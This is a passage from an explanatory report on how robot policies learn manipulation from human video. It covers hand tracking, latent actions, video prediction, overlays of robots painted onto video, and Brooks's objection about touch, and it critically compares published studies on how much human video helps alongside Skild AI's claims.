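To find the best attempts, Bahl and colleagues digitally removed the person from one video and the robot from the other, then used an action-recognition network to compare the two. This left mainly the effect on the drawer, which should be the same whoever pulled it. When they left the person and robot in the pictures, practice helped far less, and the robot's success rate was 47 percent on drawers and 53 percent on doors. WHIRL's main weakness is that the robot must practise each new task. The robot also struggled with precision. When it placed objects on shelves,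 an error of a couple of centimetres could make it hit a shelf and get stuck.

A year later, Bahl, Pathak and colleagues published *Affordances from Human Videos as a Versatile Representation for Robotics* (2023). Their model, VRB, predicts from a picture of a scene where a person would touch an object and how the hand would move next. The researchers trained it on video frames without people, because a robot usually sees an object before any hand has reached it. They took the correct answers from the rest of each video, which showed what the person did.

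VRB could learn to take the teapot by the handle and lift it. But people take the same handle to pour, wash the pot or put it away, and *Text-driven Affordance Learning from Egocentric Vision* (2024) criticizes VRB for leaving out this context. The paper also notes that VRB covers contact between hands and objects but not between tools and objects. VRB could therefore show a robot where to hold a teaspoon but not how to move it in the tea.

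### From a tracked hand to a robot command

Hand tracking comes closest to treating the person as another robot. Kareer and colleagues, most of them at Physical Intelligence, used it to give human video the same kind of action labels as teleoperated data. They recorded 14 hours of people doing four tasks, including sorting eggs and tidying a spice rack. The people wore a camera on the head and sometimes two more on the wrists. They repeated each task and kept their hands in view, so the recordings were more orderly than video of everyday life.

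Processing starts with the camera's movement, because if the tea-pourer nods, a still hand appears to move across the picture. Visual SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping) follows fixed details of the room from frame to frame and calculates how the camera moved. Other software estimates the 3D positions of 17 keypoints on each hand relative to the camera.

A gripper has one position and one orientation, but a hand has many moving parts. Kareer and colleagues therefore use the keypoints of the palm, middle finger and ring finger to define a single pose that stands in for the gripper's. This gives six numbers for each hand, three for position and three for orientation. The actions are changes in this pose relative to the present. In the usual notation for rigid motion:

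Tᵢ = CᵢHᵢ and aᵢ = T₀⁻¹Tᵢ

Here Cᵢ is the camera's pose in the room at step *i*, Hᵢ is the hand's pose relative to the camera, and Tᵢ is the hand's pose in the room. T₀ is the hand's present pose, and aᵢ is the action. With p for the hand's position and R for its rotation, the action has two parts:

Δpᵢ = R₀ᵀ(pᵢ − p₀) and ΔRᵢ = R₀ᵀRᵢ

Suppose the woman's hand starts 10 centimetres to the right of the camera, 40 in front of it and 30 below it, or (10, 40, −30). Half a second later she has leaned forward, moving the camera 5 centimetres, and her hand is at (10, 45, −20) relative to the camera. Adding the camera's movement puts the hand at (10, 50, −20) in the room's coordinates, so it has moved 10 centimetres forward and 10 up. Ignoring the camera's movement would have given only 5 centimetres of forward motion.

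The last step expresses this movement in the hand's own coordinates. If her fingers point left at the start, "forward" in the room is to the right of the hand, so Δp is (10, 0, 10). If she has also tilted the pot by 30 degrees, ΔR is a 30-degree roll around the line of her fingers. A robot can apply these six numbers wherever its gripper is, so nobody has to match the coordinates of the two kitchens. But if the robot takes the handle from above, with its gripper pointing down, the same numbers would move the pot in a different direction. The policy has to learn to correct for this from robot data.

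The resulting actions are similar to those of the two-armed mobile robots in the study, but not identical:

| Part of the action | Robot | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Left hand or gripper pose | 6 | 6 |
| Right hand or gripper pose | 6 | 6 |
| Opening of the two grippers | 2 | None |
| Movement of the base or head | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 16 | 18 |

Kareer and colleagues found it hard to estimate how far a hand is open while it holds something, so their human data has no grip label. This matters most for the tea. The model can learn from the woman where to move the pot, but it has to learn from robots when to close the gripper. In training, the researchers mixed the human recordings equally with robot data from the most similar task. This improved performance on tasks that only people had demonstrated, but only if the model had already trained on varied robot data.

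*ACE-Ego-0* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the distance from thumb to palm to estimate how far the hand is open, and scales it to the range of the robot's gripper. It places the hand's pose at the wrist, which the tracking software locates most consistently. This method produced action labels for 1,480 hours of existing head-camera video from six datasets.

Because such labels are noisy, they count for less in training. Each number *j* in the action at time *t* gets a weight:

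W(t, j) = ρ(j) × w(t, j)

ρ is 1 for positions and lower for wrist rotation and grip, which the software often gets wrong when something covers the hand. The second factor, w, falls when the tracked hand jumps in a way that no real hand could. If ρ were 0.2 for grip and a sudden jump reduced w to 0.5, an error in that grip label would count for a tenth as much as an error in a clean position label. The model still learns something about grip from people, but least at the moments when the fingers close around a handle and disappear from view. Even a perfect measure of hand opening wouldn't show how hard the hand was squeezing.

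ACE-Ego-0 also matches the timing of different recordings. A chunk of 50 actions that takes a robot one second would last 1.7 seconds in a video with 30 frames a second. Li and Zhao's team therefore fixes each chunk's duration and lets the number of actions vary.

EgoLAP describes human hand motion with the kind of phrases LAP uses for robot arms, such as "move forward 5 cm". Each phrase covers one second of motion. Some clips also have a written explanation of why the motion suits the situation, for example that both palms are pressing on the dough. Zha and Grover's team argues that earlier methods inherited the errors of hand-built processing steps. However, EgoLAP also starts from tracked hand poses, so a tracking error can still produce a wrong phrase. Rounding to whole centimetres hides the smallest errors, along with the smallest movements.

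### Codes for unlabelled movement

Ordinary internet video often doesn't allow reliable hand tracking, so another family of methods lets a network invent its own labels. Ye, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Action Pretraining from Videos*, introduced one of the best known, LAPA. An encoder E receives a frame xₜ and a frame from slightly later, and summarizes the change between them in a short code z. A decoder D then has to reconstruct the later frame from the earlier one and the code:

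z = E(xₜ, xₜ₊ₕ) and x̂ₜ₊ₕ = D(xₜ, z)

The code has to be small for this to work. LAPA's has four symbols, each with eight possible values, which gives 8⁴ = 4,096 possible codes, or 12 bits. That is far too little to describe a picture of a kitchen. The decoder already has the earlier frame, so the code is most useful if it describes what changed. LAPA calls this code a latent action, meaning that the network infers the action from its effects.

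Once the encoder has labelled the videos, a vision-language model learns to predict the code from the current frame and an instruction. Ye and colleagues then replace its output layer and fine-tune the model on robot demonstrations, 150 for each real task, so that it produces robot actions. The survey *From Video to Control* (2026) explains that the finished policy doesn't use the codes. The model uses them only to learn about movement before it has robot actions to learn from.

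The same code can have a similar meaning for different robots. In one test, one code produced a movement down and to the left in pictures of several robots. Pretraining on 220,000 clips of people handling everyday objects also raised a real robot arm's success rate from 21 percent to 34 percent.

But the code records whatever changes the picture most. When the tea-pourer turns her head, nearly every pixel changes, but closing her fingers on the handle changes only a few. Ye and colleagues found that some codes did represent camera movement. Their model was also weak at grasping. A version pretrained on robot videos without their action labels reached for objects more reliably than the best comparison model but often closed the gripper too early.

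*GALA* (2026) adds 3D shapes to the pictures to capture the missing finger movements. For each human hand, software reconstructs the surface from the video and places 1,024 points on it. For a robot hand or gripper, a program calculates the points from the robot's design and joint angles. A second code must then describe how the points move between the start and end of a short interval.

To make this code work for different hands, the researchers give the decoder the hand's starting shape. The code then only needs to describe how the hand moved, not whether it has two fingers or five. In training they also rotate, shift and rescale both sets of points together, so the network can't rely on the hand's position or size.

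When the codes were used to predict finger movement, adding the 3D points cut the average error from 15.1 degrees to 7.6. The researchers also tested whether the codes could match grasping, holding and releasing across a human hand, a gripper and two robot hands. Codes from pictures alone scored 33.4 percent, about the same as guessing among the three movements, so on this test they carried almost no shared information about what the fingers were doing. *GALA* scored higher, at 45.7 percent, but was still wrong more than half the time.

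In real-world tests with a robot hand, *GALA* succeeded 75.5 percent of the time on four tasks, including pressing a button and flipping a cup. The improvement again depends on software that reconstructs hands from video, although a major attraction of latent actions was that they could work without it.

### Predicting the rest of the video

A model can also learn by predicting what happens next in the tea clip. The following frames are the correct answer, so nobody has to label the video. To predict them well, the model has to learn that a tilted pot pours and that a mug fills from the bottom.

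Turning such predictions into movement takes a second step. UniPi, an earlier method that Ye and colleagues used for comparison, generates a video of the task, then uses an inverse dynamics model to infer the action between each frame and the next. The inverse dynamics model has to train on robot recordings, where the actions are known. UniPi handled simple tasks well, but on longer ones its videos often showed the wrong plan.

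World-action models combine the two steps by predicting future video and robot actions together. Video without robot actions can train the video prediction, and robot recordings can train both. *GALA* reports that DiT4DiT, a 2026 model of this kind, succeeded 56.7 percent of the time on a set of simulated tabletop tasks, while GALA's own model reached 68.3 percent. The two models differed in more than their method and training data, so the scores don't show which approach is better.

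*WALA* (2026) combines this kind of prediction with latent actions. Its codes help predict what will happen and are the only input to the part of the network that produces robot commands. LAPA, by contrast, discards its code-predicting layer before the robot acts.

Future-video prediction can draw on more data than most other methods. The survey *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (2026) lists more than 270 million web clips for Gen2Act, which generates a video of a person doing the task and uses it to guide a robot. It lists 3.6 million clips for Villa-X, a latent-action method. However, a generated video can look right while being physically wrong. For example, a pot might pour before it has tilted far enough, or pass slightly through the fingers holding it. A robot copying those frames would miss the mug or drop the pot.

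### Painting in a robot

The remaining method changes the video so that it appears to show a robot. In *Phantom* (2025), Lepert, Fang and Bohg estimate the pose of the human hand and draw the target robot in the same pose. In one version they first black out the hand. This leaves a black hand-shaped patch in the training images, so they add a similar patch to the camera images when the robot performs the task. A separate network predicts the shape of that patch.

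*Masquerade* (2025) applies the idea to existing video of everyday activities. It paints robots over the people in 675,000 frames, trains a vision network on the edited frames, and adds 50 real robot demonstrations for each task. The full benefit required both painting in the robots and continuing to use human video during robot training.

Painting deals mainly with appearance. It still needs an estimate of the hand's pose, and it can draw a robot in a position that the real arm couldn't reach. The painted gripper may also appear to hold the teapot by a part that it couldn't grip. *Masquerade* lists better overlays, head-camera movement and robot hands with several fingers as problems for future work. Levine criticized this kind of editing for hiding detail that a large model could have used.

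### Which method does Skild use?

Skild AI has not published which of these methods it uses. In January, it called the embodiment gap a "massive translation problem" and credited omni-bodied learning with solving it, but did not explain how its model gets a training signal from a video. In August, it said that later posts would explain how it trains S1.

The founders' earlier research is only a rough guide to how Skild uses human video. It covered visual features, contact points and practice on the robot, but the field has since moved towards hand tracking and latent actions. Skild might also need no action labels for some of its human video, because S1 takes a demonstration as input. A human clip could show the task while a robot recording supplies the actions to learn. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Skild uses its billions of internet videos to teach its model how to move, what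 to look at, or which task to do.

### The objection from touch

All these methods use information about sight and movement. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Baxter factory robot, thinks that this is the wrong data for teaching dexterity. Brooks (2025), in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, was responding to humanoid companies, particularly Figure and Tesla, that planned to train robots by showing them video of people. His argument has five steps:

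1. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers first put the raw data into a form that kept the right information. Speech systems, for example, split sound into frequency bands.
2. Engineers could do this because people had already learned to record and transmit sound, pictures and writing in forms that another person could understand later.
3. Human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch and force.
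4. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back, and video leaves it out entirely.
5. Robots that learn only from video will therefore not become dexterous, however much of it they get.

An experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden supports the third step. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled, dropped matches and took about four times as long. Brooks also cites an estimate that the hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Different receptors respond to different things, including the tiny vibrations when an object begins to slip.

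The match experiment is weaker evidence for the conclusion than it first appears. The woman still lit the match, using her eyes and the feeling left in the rest of her hand. This suggests that feeling in the fingertips makes the task faster and more reliable but isn't required. However, she had decades of practice with working fingertips, which a robot that learns from video has never had.

The first step is also weaker than the rest. A well-designed form of input helped in all three fields, but this doesn't prove that learning would have failed without it. Engineers have since built image models with much less built-in structure than the ones Brooks describes, and used more data to compensate. But no amount of data can restore a signal that nobody recorded, so the objection still holds even if its historical argument is too strong.

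Brooks adds that robots may be learning the wrong thing as well as learning from the wrong data. Most policies map current sensor readings directly to an action. He suspects that people follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, so a robot would have to learn both the plan and the adjustments. Models that divide a task into written steps have something like a plan, but they don't use touch to adjust it.

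### Where the missing forces could come from

Everyone in this dispute accepts that video doesn't record touch. They disagree about whether a robot needs as much touch data as video, or can learn most of a task by watching and the rest from a much smaller source of data.

Skild responded in January by adding less than an hour of robot data for each skill. Such data can contain some information about force even without a touch sensor. An operator who wants a firm grip commands the gripper to close further than the handle allows, so the motor keeps pressing, and the policy learns that command. Brooks, however, endorses Benjie Holson's complaint that operators get little sense of force, control fingers crudely and can position things only to within about one to three centimetres.

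Later results weaken that answer. Brooks had used Holson's list of chores to illustrate human dexterity, but robots have since spread peanut butter and inserted a key without measuring force. This shows that some delicate tasks don't need a touch sensor. It doesn't show that a robot could learn them from human video, because these robots learned from robot data.

Gloves can record some of what video misses. Brooks points to a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT in which a robot hand sits about 10 centimetres from the wearer's own and copies its movements. The robot hand has touch sensors, and the wearer feels some of the force on its joints. The recording pairs the wearer's finger movements with the robot hand's touch readings. Skild has added gloves to its data sources, but a company has to pay people to wear them, and they can't add touch data to existing videos.

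Force sensing on the robot, as in *FACTR 2*, is another partial remedy. The method can add force data to robot recordings without new sensors, but it measures the force on the whole arm and can't detect a handle slipping slightly against one finger. It also can't measure how hard the woman in the video was holding the teapot, so the robot has to find a suitable grip itself.

A robot can find it through practice. In simulation, the program calculates every contact force, and a policy can learn from millions of failed grips, though Goldberg's doubts about simulated friction apply especially to fingertips. WHIRL shows that practice can also work on a real robot without touch sensors: its robot got better at opening drawers by varying its movements and looking at the results. Drawers suit this method because a failed pull usually leaves them closed and ready for another attempt. A match may break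 and a full teapot may spill, so a robot would need either many replacements or a good simulation of both.

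## How much human video helps robots

Researchers can measure how much human video helps a robot by training the same policy with and without the video and comparing the results. Four groups published such experiments between December 2025 and November 2026. Their findings ranged from no benefit to an improvement from failing every attempt to succeeding nine times out of ten. The results differ mainly because the groups gave their robots different amounts of other training and compared human video with different baselines.

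### Fourteen hours of chores

Kareer and colleagues recorded 14 hours of people doing four chores: three hours each of tidying a spice rack, tidying the top of a dresser and clearing a table, and five of sorting eggs. Each chore included something missing from the robot data. The spice rack and the dresser were in homes where the robots had never worked. The table held kitchen tools as well as the usual dishes and rubbish. Robots had packed eggs into cartons before, but only people had sorted them by colour.

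The researchers fine-tuned one copy of π0.5 on robot data from the most similar task, and another on an equal mix of that data and the human recordings.

| Chore | New in the human recordings | Robot data only | Robot and human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spice rack | The home | 32% | 71% |
| Dresser | The home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | The objects | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs | The sorting rule | 57% | 78% |

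The first two rows count successful attempts, and the last two count objects or eggs put in the right place. A robot that places eggs at random in two cartons gets about half right, so the model without human data had barely learned to sort.

The human recordings improved both the choice of steps and the movements. For the spice rack and the dresser, π0.5 first produces a short written instruction, such as "pick up the spice bottle", and then the movements to carry it out. It worked best when trained on human data for both. With human data only for the instructions, the robot sometimes went for bottles that were already on the tray. With human data only for the movements, the model kept producing the same instruction long after the robot had picked up the bottle.

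How much human recordings helped depended on what the model had already learned from robots. Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment with models pretrained on different shares of the variety in Physical Intelligence's robot data. With no robot pretraining, or with a quarter of the variety, adding human recordings didn't help. On the dresser task, they didn't help even with half the variety, and may have made performance worse. The gains were large with three-quarters or more, and grew again when the pretraining also included other kinds of robot.

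The model's internal activity changed in parallel. Without robot pretraining, human and robot recordings produced separate clusters of activity, which overlapped more as the pretraining became more varied. The researchers think a model that learned from many scenes, tasks and bodies represents a person's movements in much the same way as a robot's. The overlap fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

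This is encouraging for Skild because it supports the idea that a person can be treated as one more body, and that experience with many bodies makes this easier. But that experience came from a large collection of teleoperated robot data, a kind of data that Skild's January plan reserved for post-training. Human video supplemented it, which is the role Sergey Levine, a co-author, had argued for in his essay on substitute data. Simulated robots might provide the necessary variety instead, but Kareer and colleagues didn't test that. Their results fit Skild's later decision to include teleoperation in pretraining better than they fit its original plan.

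They also compared human recordings with a similar amount of data from the robot itself. On the eggs and the dresser, the human data was nearly as good. On the table, it scored 25 percent, against 65 percent for the robot data. (The main test gave 63 percent for human data on this chore, so the 25 and 63 percent figures can't come from the same set-up and scoring.) Adding 7.45 hours of data from a different robot, a UR5 arm, improved table clearing about as much as the human data did, but less than data from the target robot.

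### From 1,000 to 20,000 hours

In *EgoScale*, a project led by NVIDIA, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) pretrained a VLA on 20,854 hours of human video from head cameras in homes, shops, factories and other workplaces. The recordings covered 6,015 tasks and 43,237 objects. Software estimated the position of each hand and converted it into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 degrees of freedom. This pretraining stage used no robot data.

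To find out what the extra hours were worth, the researchers trained separate models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours. They then measured how badly each one predicted the hand movements in 2,000 human recordings that they had held back. They fitted the errors with

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln(D)

where L is the mean squared error and D is the amount of human data. The paper defines D as a number of hours, but that can't be right, because the formula would then give an error of about −0.006 at 20,000 hours and a squared error can't be negative. It makes sense if D is in thousands of hours. The error then falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000.

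Under this law, each doubling of the data reduces the error by the same amount, 0.003 × ln 2, or about 0.002. The first doubling takes 1,000 more hours, and a doubling from 20,000 hours takes 20,000 more. The fit is almost perfect, but it has only five points. The law also can't hold forever, because the predicted error reaches zero at about 3 million hours, so the real curve has to flatten before then. Under Generalist's power law, the predicted error shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

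Zheng and Niu's team tested whether learning to predict human hand movements helps a robot. They used a two-armed robot with 22-joint hands and five difficult tasks: rolling up a shirt, separating one card from a deck, moving fruit with tongs, unscrewing a bottle cap, and transferring liquid with a syringe. The robot had 100 teleoperated demonstrations of each task, except shirt rolling, which had 20. Its average completion score, which gives credit for partial progress, rose from 0.30 after pretraining on 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 after 20,000 hours.

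If the score kept rising by the same amount with each doubling, it would reach 1 at about 170,000 hours. Scores usually flatten as they approach the maximum, so the real requirement is probably higher, but still far less data than trillions of trajectories.

Labeling finger movements also helped. When the researchers pretrained with wrist movements alone, the robot often held tools too weakly or closed its hand too early. This suggests that a record of finger movements helps a robot learn to grasp even though it contains no forces, which weakens the objection that video doesn't capture touch.

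### The missing link between hand and robot

The 100 demonstrations per task don't show whether a robot can learn a new skill mainly from people. Zheng and Niu's team tested this by adding a middle stage of training on 344 tabletop tasks that both people and the robot performed. The people wore gloves and wrist trackers, and their cameras matched the robot's. This stage used about 50 hours of human data and only 4 hours of robot data.

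The team then gave the model one robot demonstration of folding a shirt and 100 human ones, and it scored 0.88. For unscrewing water bottles, it had one robot demonstration and 100 human ones for each of three bottles, and scored 0.55. Models trained without the large human pretraining or without the matched middle stage failed at both tasks.

These scores appear as success rates in the main text, but the scoring rules in the appendix award 0.4 for folding a single sleeve, so 0.88 may not mean that the robot finished 88 percent of the shirts. The tasks were new, but the researchers attribute the success to movements they shared with the tasks in the middle stage.

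The same human pretraining also helped a Unitree G1 with a three-fingered hand that has only 7 degrees of freedom. Success rose by more than 30 percentage points on both test tasks, putting a pen in a bin and putting dishes in a rack. This is good evidence that what a model learns from human fingers can transfer to a simpler hand, although the model also needed new input and output layers and some G1 data in the middle stage.

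### Human video against robot data, hour for hour

EgoScale compared more human video with less. Levine raised a different question, whether an equal amount of robot data would be better, and Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *HumanScale*. They pretrained one copy of a world-action model on 5,000 hours of head-camera video and another on 5,000 hours of recordings from several kinds of robot. The human video came from HumanNet, a web collection with over 800,000 hours of head-camera footage, and software estimated the hand positions.

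Both models then trained on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations, 100 for each of 15 tasks. The researchers measured each model's error in predicting a real robot's actions in new recordings of those tasks and of 25 tasks that the robot demonstrations hadn't covered. The errors for the model without pretraining are calculated from the percentages the researchers report.

| Pretraining | Error on the 15 trained tasks | Error on the 25 new tasks |
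|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.0103 | About 0.0268 |
| 5,000 hours of robot data | 0.0071 | 0.0254 |
| 5,000 hours of human video | 0.0067 | 0.0204 |

Robot data and human video were almost equally useful on the trained tasks. On the new tasks, robot data reduced the error by only about 5 percent, and increasing it from 100 to 5,000 hours brought no consistent improvement. Human video reduced the error by 24 percent and was still helping at 5,000 hours.

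Ma and colleagues attribute this to variety. Robot recordings tend to repeat a limited set of tasks at the same few workstations, with long pauses and slow arm movements. In their data, 100 hours of human video contained about 45,000 trajectories, while 100 hours of robot data contained about 8,000. The results might have been closer if the comparison had used equal numbers of trajectories. But hours are a reasonable unit for deciding what to collect, and an hour of human video is also cheaper.

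A more serious weakness is that Ma and colleagues kept every test task out of the robot pretraining data but describe no similar filter for the human video. People in the video may well have been doing some of the 25 "new" tasks. The comparison is still relevant to Skild, because covering such tasks is one of the main reasons to use human video, but it doesn't show that human video teaches a model to generalize better from the same set of tasks.

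The most impressive results in *HumanScale* come from a different comparison. On a real two-armed robot, the model pretrained on human video succeeded 92.5 percent of the time with familiar objects and 90 percent with unfamiliar ones. A model with no robot-action pretraining of any kind succeeded 40 percent of the time with familiar objects and never with unfamiliar ones. Ma and colleagues didn't include the robot-pretrained model in this test, so it shows that pretraining on human video is much better than no pretraining, but not how it compares with pretraining on robot data.

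*Open-HumanWAM* (2026), by many of the same researchers, partly fills that gap with success rates from RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark. Pretraining on human video beat pretraining on an equal amount of robot data at 500, 1,000 and 5,000 hours. Together, the two studies are the strongest evidence so far against Levine's view that a model needs real robot data as its foundation. They aren't conclusive, because much of the robot data came from public datasets of the repetitive kind that Ma and colleagues criticize. Physical Intelligence has collected more varied data, but nobody outside the company can run the same comparison with it.

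### Better at reaching than at gripping

Most developers will use human and robot data together, so they need to know what human video adds to robot data they already have. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping robot data fixed at 354 hours and varying the amount of human data. The researchers cut about 18,000 hours of human recordings into complete actions and removed clips with poor pictures or hand tracking, which left about 1,850 hours. They then trained models on 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 percent of that.

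Human data always supplied 75 percent of the training samples, so the model trained repeatedly on the same 18 hours at the lowest setting and on much more varied data at the highest, with the same amount of training. This design isolates the value of new human recordings well, but it means that even the model at the lowest setting benefited somewhat from human data.

Going from 1 to 100 percent reduced the error in predicting where the robot's wrist would move:

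| Test data | VLA | World-action model |
|---|---|---|
| Real two-armed robot | 20.2% lower | 18.8% lower |
| Simulated humanoid | 14.6% lower | 9.6% lower |

Because these errors are squared, the typical distance by which a prediction misses falls by only about half as much, by 5 percent in the worst case and 11 percent in the best. If a model had been misplacing the wrist by 2 centimetres, a hundred times as much human data would reduce that to about 1.8 centimetres at best.

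The errors for wrist rotation and fingertip position did not fall consistently. Yuan and colleagues suggest that software tracks hands accurately enough to capture a reach but not a small turn of the wrist or adjustment of a finger. They add that human and robot fingers may need different adjustments to keep hold of the same object. Rodney Brooks would expect poor results for fingers because nobody recorded touch. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Better cameras would help with tracking errors but wouldn't supply the missing force data.

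Finger labels clearly helped in *EgoScale*, but both findings could be correct because the studies differed in two ways. First, *EgoStudy* represented the hand by the positions and rotations of the fingertips. *EgoScale* also tested a fingertip format and found it unreliable, because a small error at the tip could translate into an impossible set of joint angles. Converting human hands directly into the joint angles of the robot hand worked better. Second, *EgoScale* measured the value of having finger labels at all, while *EgoStudy* measured the value of adding more of them.

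### Is the gain in success real?

Yuan and colleagues also tested whether lower errors led to better control. They trained each model further on robot data, then ran it 240 times in simulation, ten times on each of 24 tasks. Using all of the human data instead of 1 percent raised the VLA's success rate from 38.3 to 43.8 percent and the world-action model's from 39.6 to 45.4 percent.

That is 13 more successes for the VLA and 14 more for the world-action model. The standard error of a difference between two success rates p₁ and p₂, with n attempts each, is

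√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

For the VLA, this comes to 4.5 percentage points, almost as large as the gain. The 95 percent range for the true gain runs from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 14 for the VLA, and from a loss of 3 to a gain of 15 for the world-action model. Either gain alone could be due to chance. Pooling the two results gives an average gain of 5.6 points, with a range from about −1 to 12, so a real improvement is likely but not certain.

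This calculation treats every attempt as independent. If both versions of a model faced the same tasks and starting scenes, the uncertainty from the attempts would be somewhat smaller. Retraining the same model from a different random start could also change its score, which would add uncertainty. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of this size, the researchers would have needed about 1,300 attempts for each model.

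Even if the gain is real, it is small for a hundredfold increase in human data. Li and Zhao's team's model, ACE-Ego-0, reached 72.8 percent on RoboCasa's tabletop tasks for the same simulated humanoid. It used less human video (1,480 hours) but 4,530 hours of robot and simulation data. The two projects also used different models and training methods, so the extra robot data can't be credited with the whole difference. But a gap of more than 25 points suggests that the quantity of human video was not what limited Yuan and colleagues' models.

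Data preparation and the choice of model also mattered. Clips of complete actions worked better than long unsplit recordings, and detailed descriptions worked better than labels of one verb and one noun. A world-action model built on a 14-billion-parameter video model improved with more human data, but one built on a 5-billion-parameter model struggled to. Skild would therefore need more than a large supply of video to get the benefits these studies report.

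### Why the answers differ

| Study | Compared human video with | Robot data for the tested task | Robot's hands | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kareer and colleagues | No human video | A similar task only | Grippers | Real-robot performance |
| EgoScale | Less or no human video | 20 to 100 demonstrations in the main tests | 22-joint hands | Real-robot performance |
| HumanScale | Equal robot data, or none | 100 demonstrations, or none | Grippers | Prediction error |
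| EgoStudy | Less human video, with robot data fixed | The benchmark's robot dataset | Five-fingered hands | Prediction error and simulated success |

How much human video helps depends heavily on how much robot data the policy has already trained on. If a policy has trained on only a few hundred demonstrations of a few tasks, almost any varied pretraining will help it handle an unfamiliar cup. A policy already trained on hundreds of hours of robot data has less to gain. This is why human video could take a robot from zero to 90 percent in *HumanScale* but add only about five points in *EgoStudy*.

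Studies disagree about whether robot pretraining has to come first. Kareer and colleagues found that human data was useless without it, whereas *EgoScale* and *HumanScale* report large gains from pretraining on human data alone. The results probably differ because the studies used human data for different purposes. In the two larger studies, the model learned about handling objects in general from human data, then learned the task being tested from robot demonstrations. In Kareer and colleagues' experiment, the new information, such as how to sort the eggs, appeared only in the human recordings. The model had to translate it from a person to a robot, which it could do only if it had already learned how the two corresponded.

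The shirt-folding test in *EgoScale* also relied mostly on people to show the new task, and it failed without the middle stage. So both studies suggest that learning a particular skill from people requires some earlier link between human and robot movement. Kareer and colleagues needed a large and varied collection of robot data to make that link. Zheng and Niu's team pretrained on 20,000 hours of human video and then needed only 4 hours of robot data, which they matched closely to recordings of people doing the same tasks with the same cameras. Their result is much more encouraging for a company that wants to avoid teleoperation.

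Which improvements are useful depends on the type of hand. A gripper needs to reach the right place at the right angle and close, so better wrist movement helps it a lot. It helps less when a five-fingered hand has to separate a card from a deck.

All four studies used video with tracked or estimated hand positions, mostly from head cameras. None of them tested the tutorials and other ordinary footage that make up most online video. *HumanScale* comes closest because it used video from the web, but that video was first-person, and researchers had selected and labelled it. The evidence that video without hand labels helps robots, such as Ye and colleagues' test of latent actions, is weaker.

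Embo (2026), a start-up that introduced itself on 23 November, plans to use that larger supply by pretraining a model from scratch to predict internet video. It would then fine-tune the model on data from its own humanoids and improve it through practice in scenes the model generates. This is close to Skild's original idea, but with a learned video model instead of a conventional simulator. Embo's announcement contains no test results, so for now it shows only that other well-funded researchers find the idea plausible.

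### Skild's hour of robot data

In a January post, Skild AI said its model learns new skills "by watching videos alone", but the recipe it described also includes up to an hour of robot data. The post includes no success rates, numbers of attempts or comparison with another model.

The amount of data in an hour of recording also varies widely. Kareer and colleagues recorded 400 demonstrations of table clearing with a UR5 robot arm in 7.45 hours, or about 54 an hour. The middle stage of *EgoScale* used about 1,720 short robot trajectories recorded in 4 hours, or 430 an hour. At either rate, Skild's hour could contain more than the one demonstration that Zheng and Niu's team used for folding a shirt.

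Skild's claim is believable, because published systems have learned new tasks from human recordings and less than an hour of robot data per task, at least after suitable earlier training. But the claim is weaker than it sounds, because a good pretrained model may not need the video. After pretraining, Generalist's GEN-1 mastered simple tasks with about as much robot data and no further human video of those tasks. If Skild's model can do something similar, most of what it learns about a new task could come from the hour of robot data.

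To compare Skild's method with the others, outsiders would need to know:

- how often the robot succeeded at each task, in how many attempts, and what counted as a success;
- how well the same model did with the same robot data but without the videos;
- how well it did when operators spent the time needed to collect the videos on recording more robot data instead;
- how many hours of video it used for each skill, whether people filmed them for the purpose or Skild found them online, and whether they came with hand positions;
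- how many demonstrations the robot data contained, and whether they showed the new skill itself or a related one;
- how much teleoperated data the model had already trained on, and whether any of it came from the same robot or included a similar task;
- whether the test used new objects and rooms, or the ones in the videos and demonstrations.

The most informative result would be how well Skild's model performs without the human videos. Kareer and colleagues' egg test is persuasive because their model sorted eggs at close to chance without human recordings and got 78 percent right with them. Skild could run the same test on any of its January skills, with no new robot data, by leaving out the videos and repeating the fine-tuning.

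## Learning a task from one video

In January, Skild AI's model needed up to an hour of robot data and a round of training for each new skill. S1, which the company introduced in August 2026, needs neither. Someone films the task once, the model takes the video as input, and the robot attempts the task without any change to the model's weights. Skild AI showed S1 potting a plant, cooking pancakes, making pour-over coffee and assembling a kit, tasks that take up to ten minutes and dozens of steps. The company says none of them appeared in S1's training data.

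### Three ways to specify a task

An arm can get the job of making tea from a written instruction, from fine-tuning on videos of tea-making, or from a video in its input. With the weights θ written out, and the instruction ℓ separated from the robot's observations oₜ, the three policies are:

- **Written instruction:** π_θ(Aₜ | oₜ, ℓ)
- **Fine-tuning:** π_θ′(Aₜ | oₜ, ℓ)
- **Video prompt:** π_θ(Aₜ | oₜ, V)

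Fine-tuning changes θ to θ′, and afterwards the robot can make tea without the videos. A video prompt leaves θ unchanged, so the model needs the video V each time it makes tea, and without V it is no better at the job than before. Replacing V with a video of coffee-making switches the robot to that job at once. Some systems, such as the one in *One-shot Human Video-Guided Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), use words and video together, but in S1's training only the demonstration specifies the task.

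Skild argues for using video to teach tasks that people would rather show than describe, such as folding a fitted sheet or tying a knot. It accepts that words are enough for a request like "hand me the mug".

The idea is older than S1. Researchers were publishing on one-shot imitation by 2017, and Abhinav Gupta, now Skild's president, co-wrote a paper on it with Sudeep Dasari in 2021. Skild mainly adds scale and much longer tasks.

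### Making the model use the video

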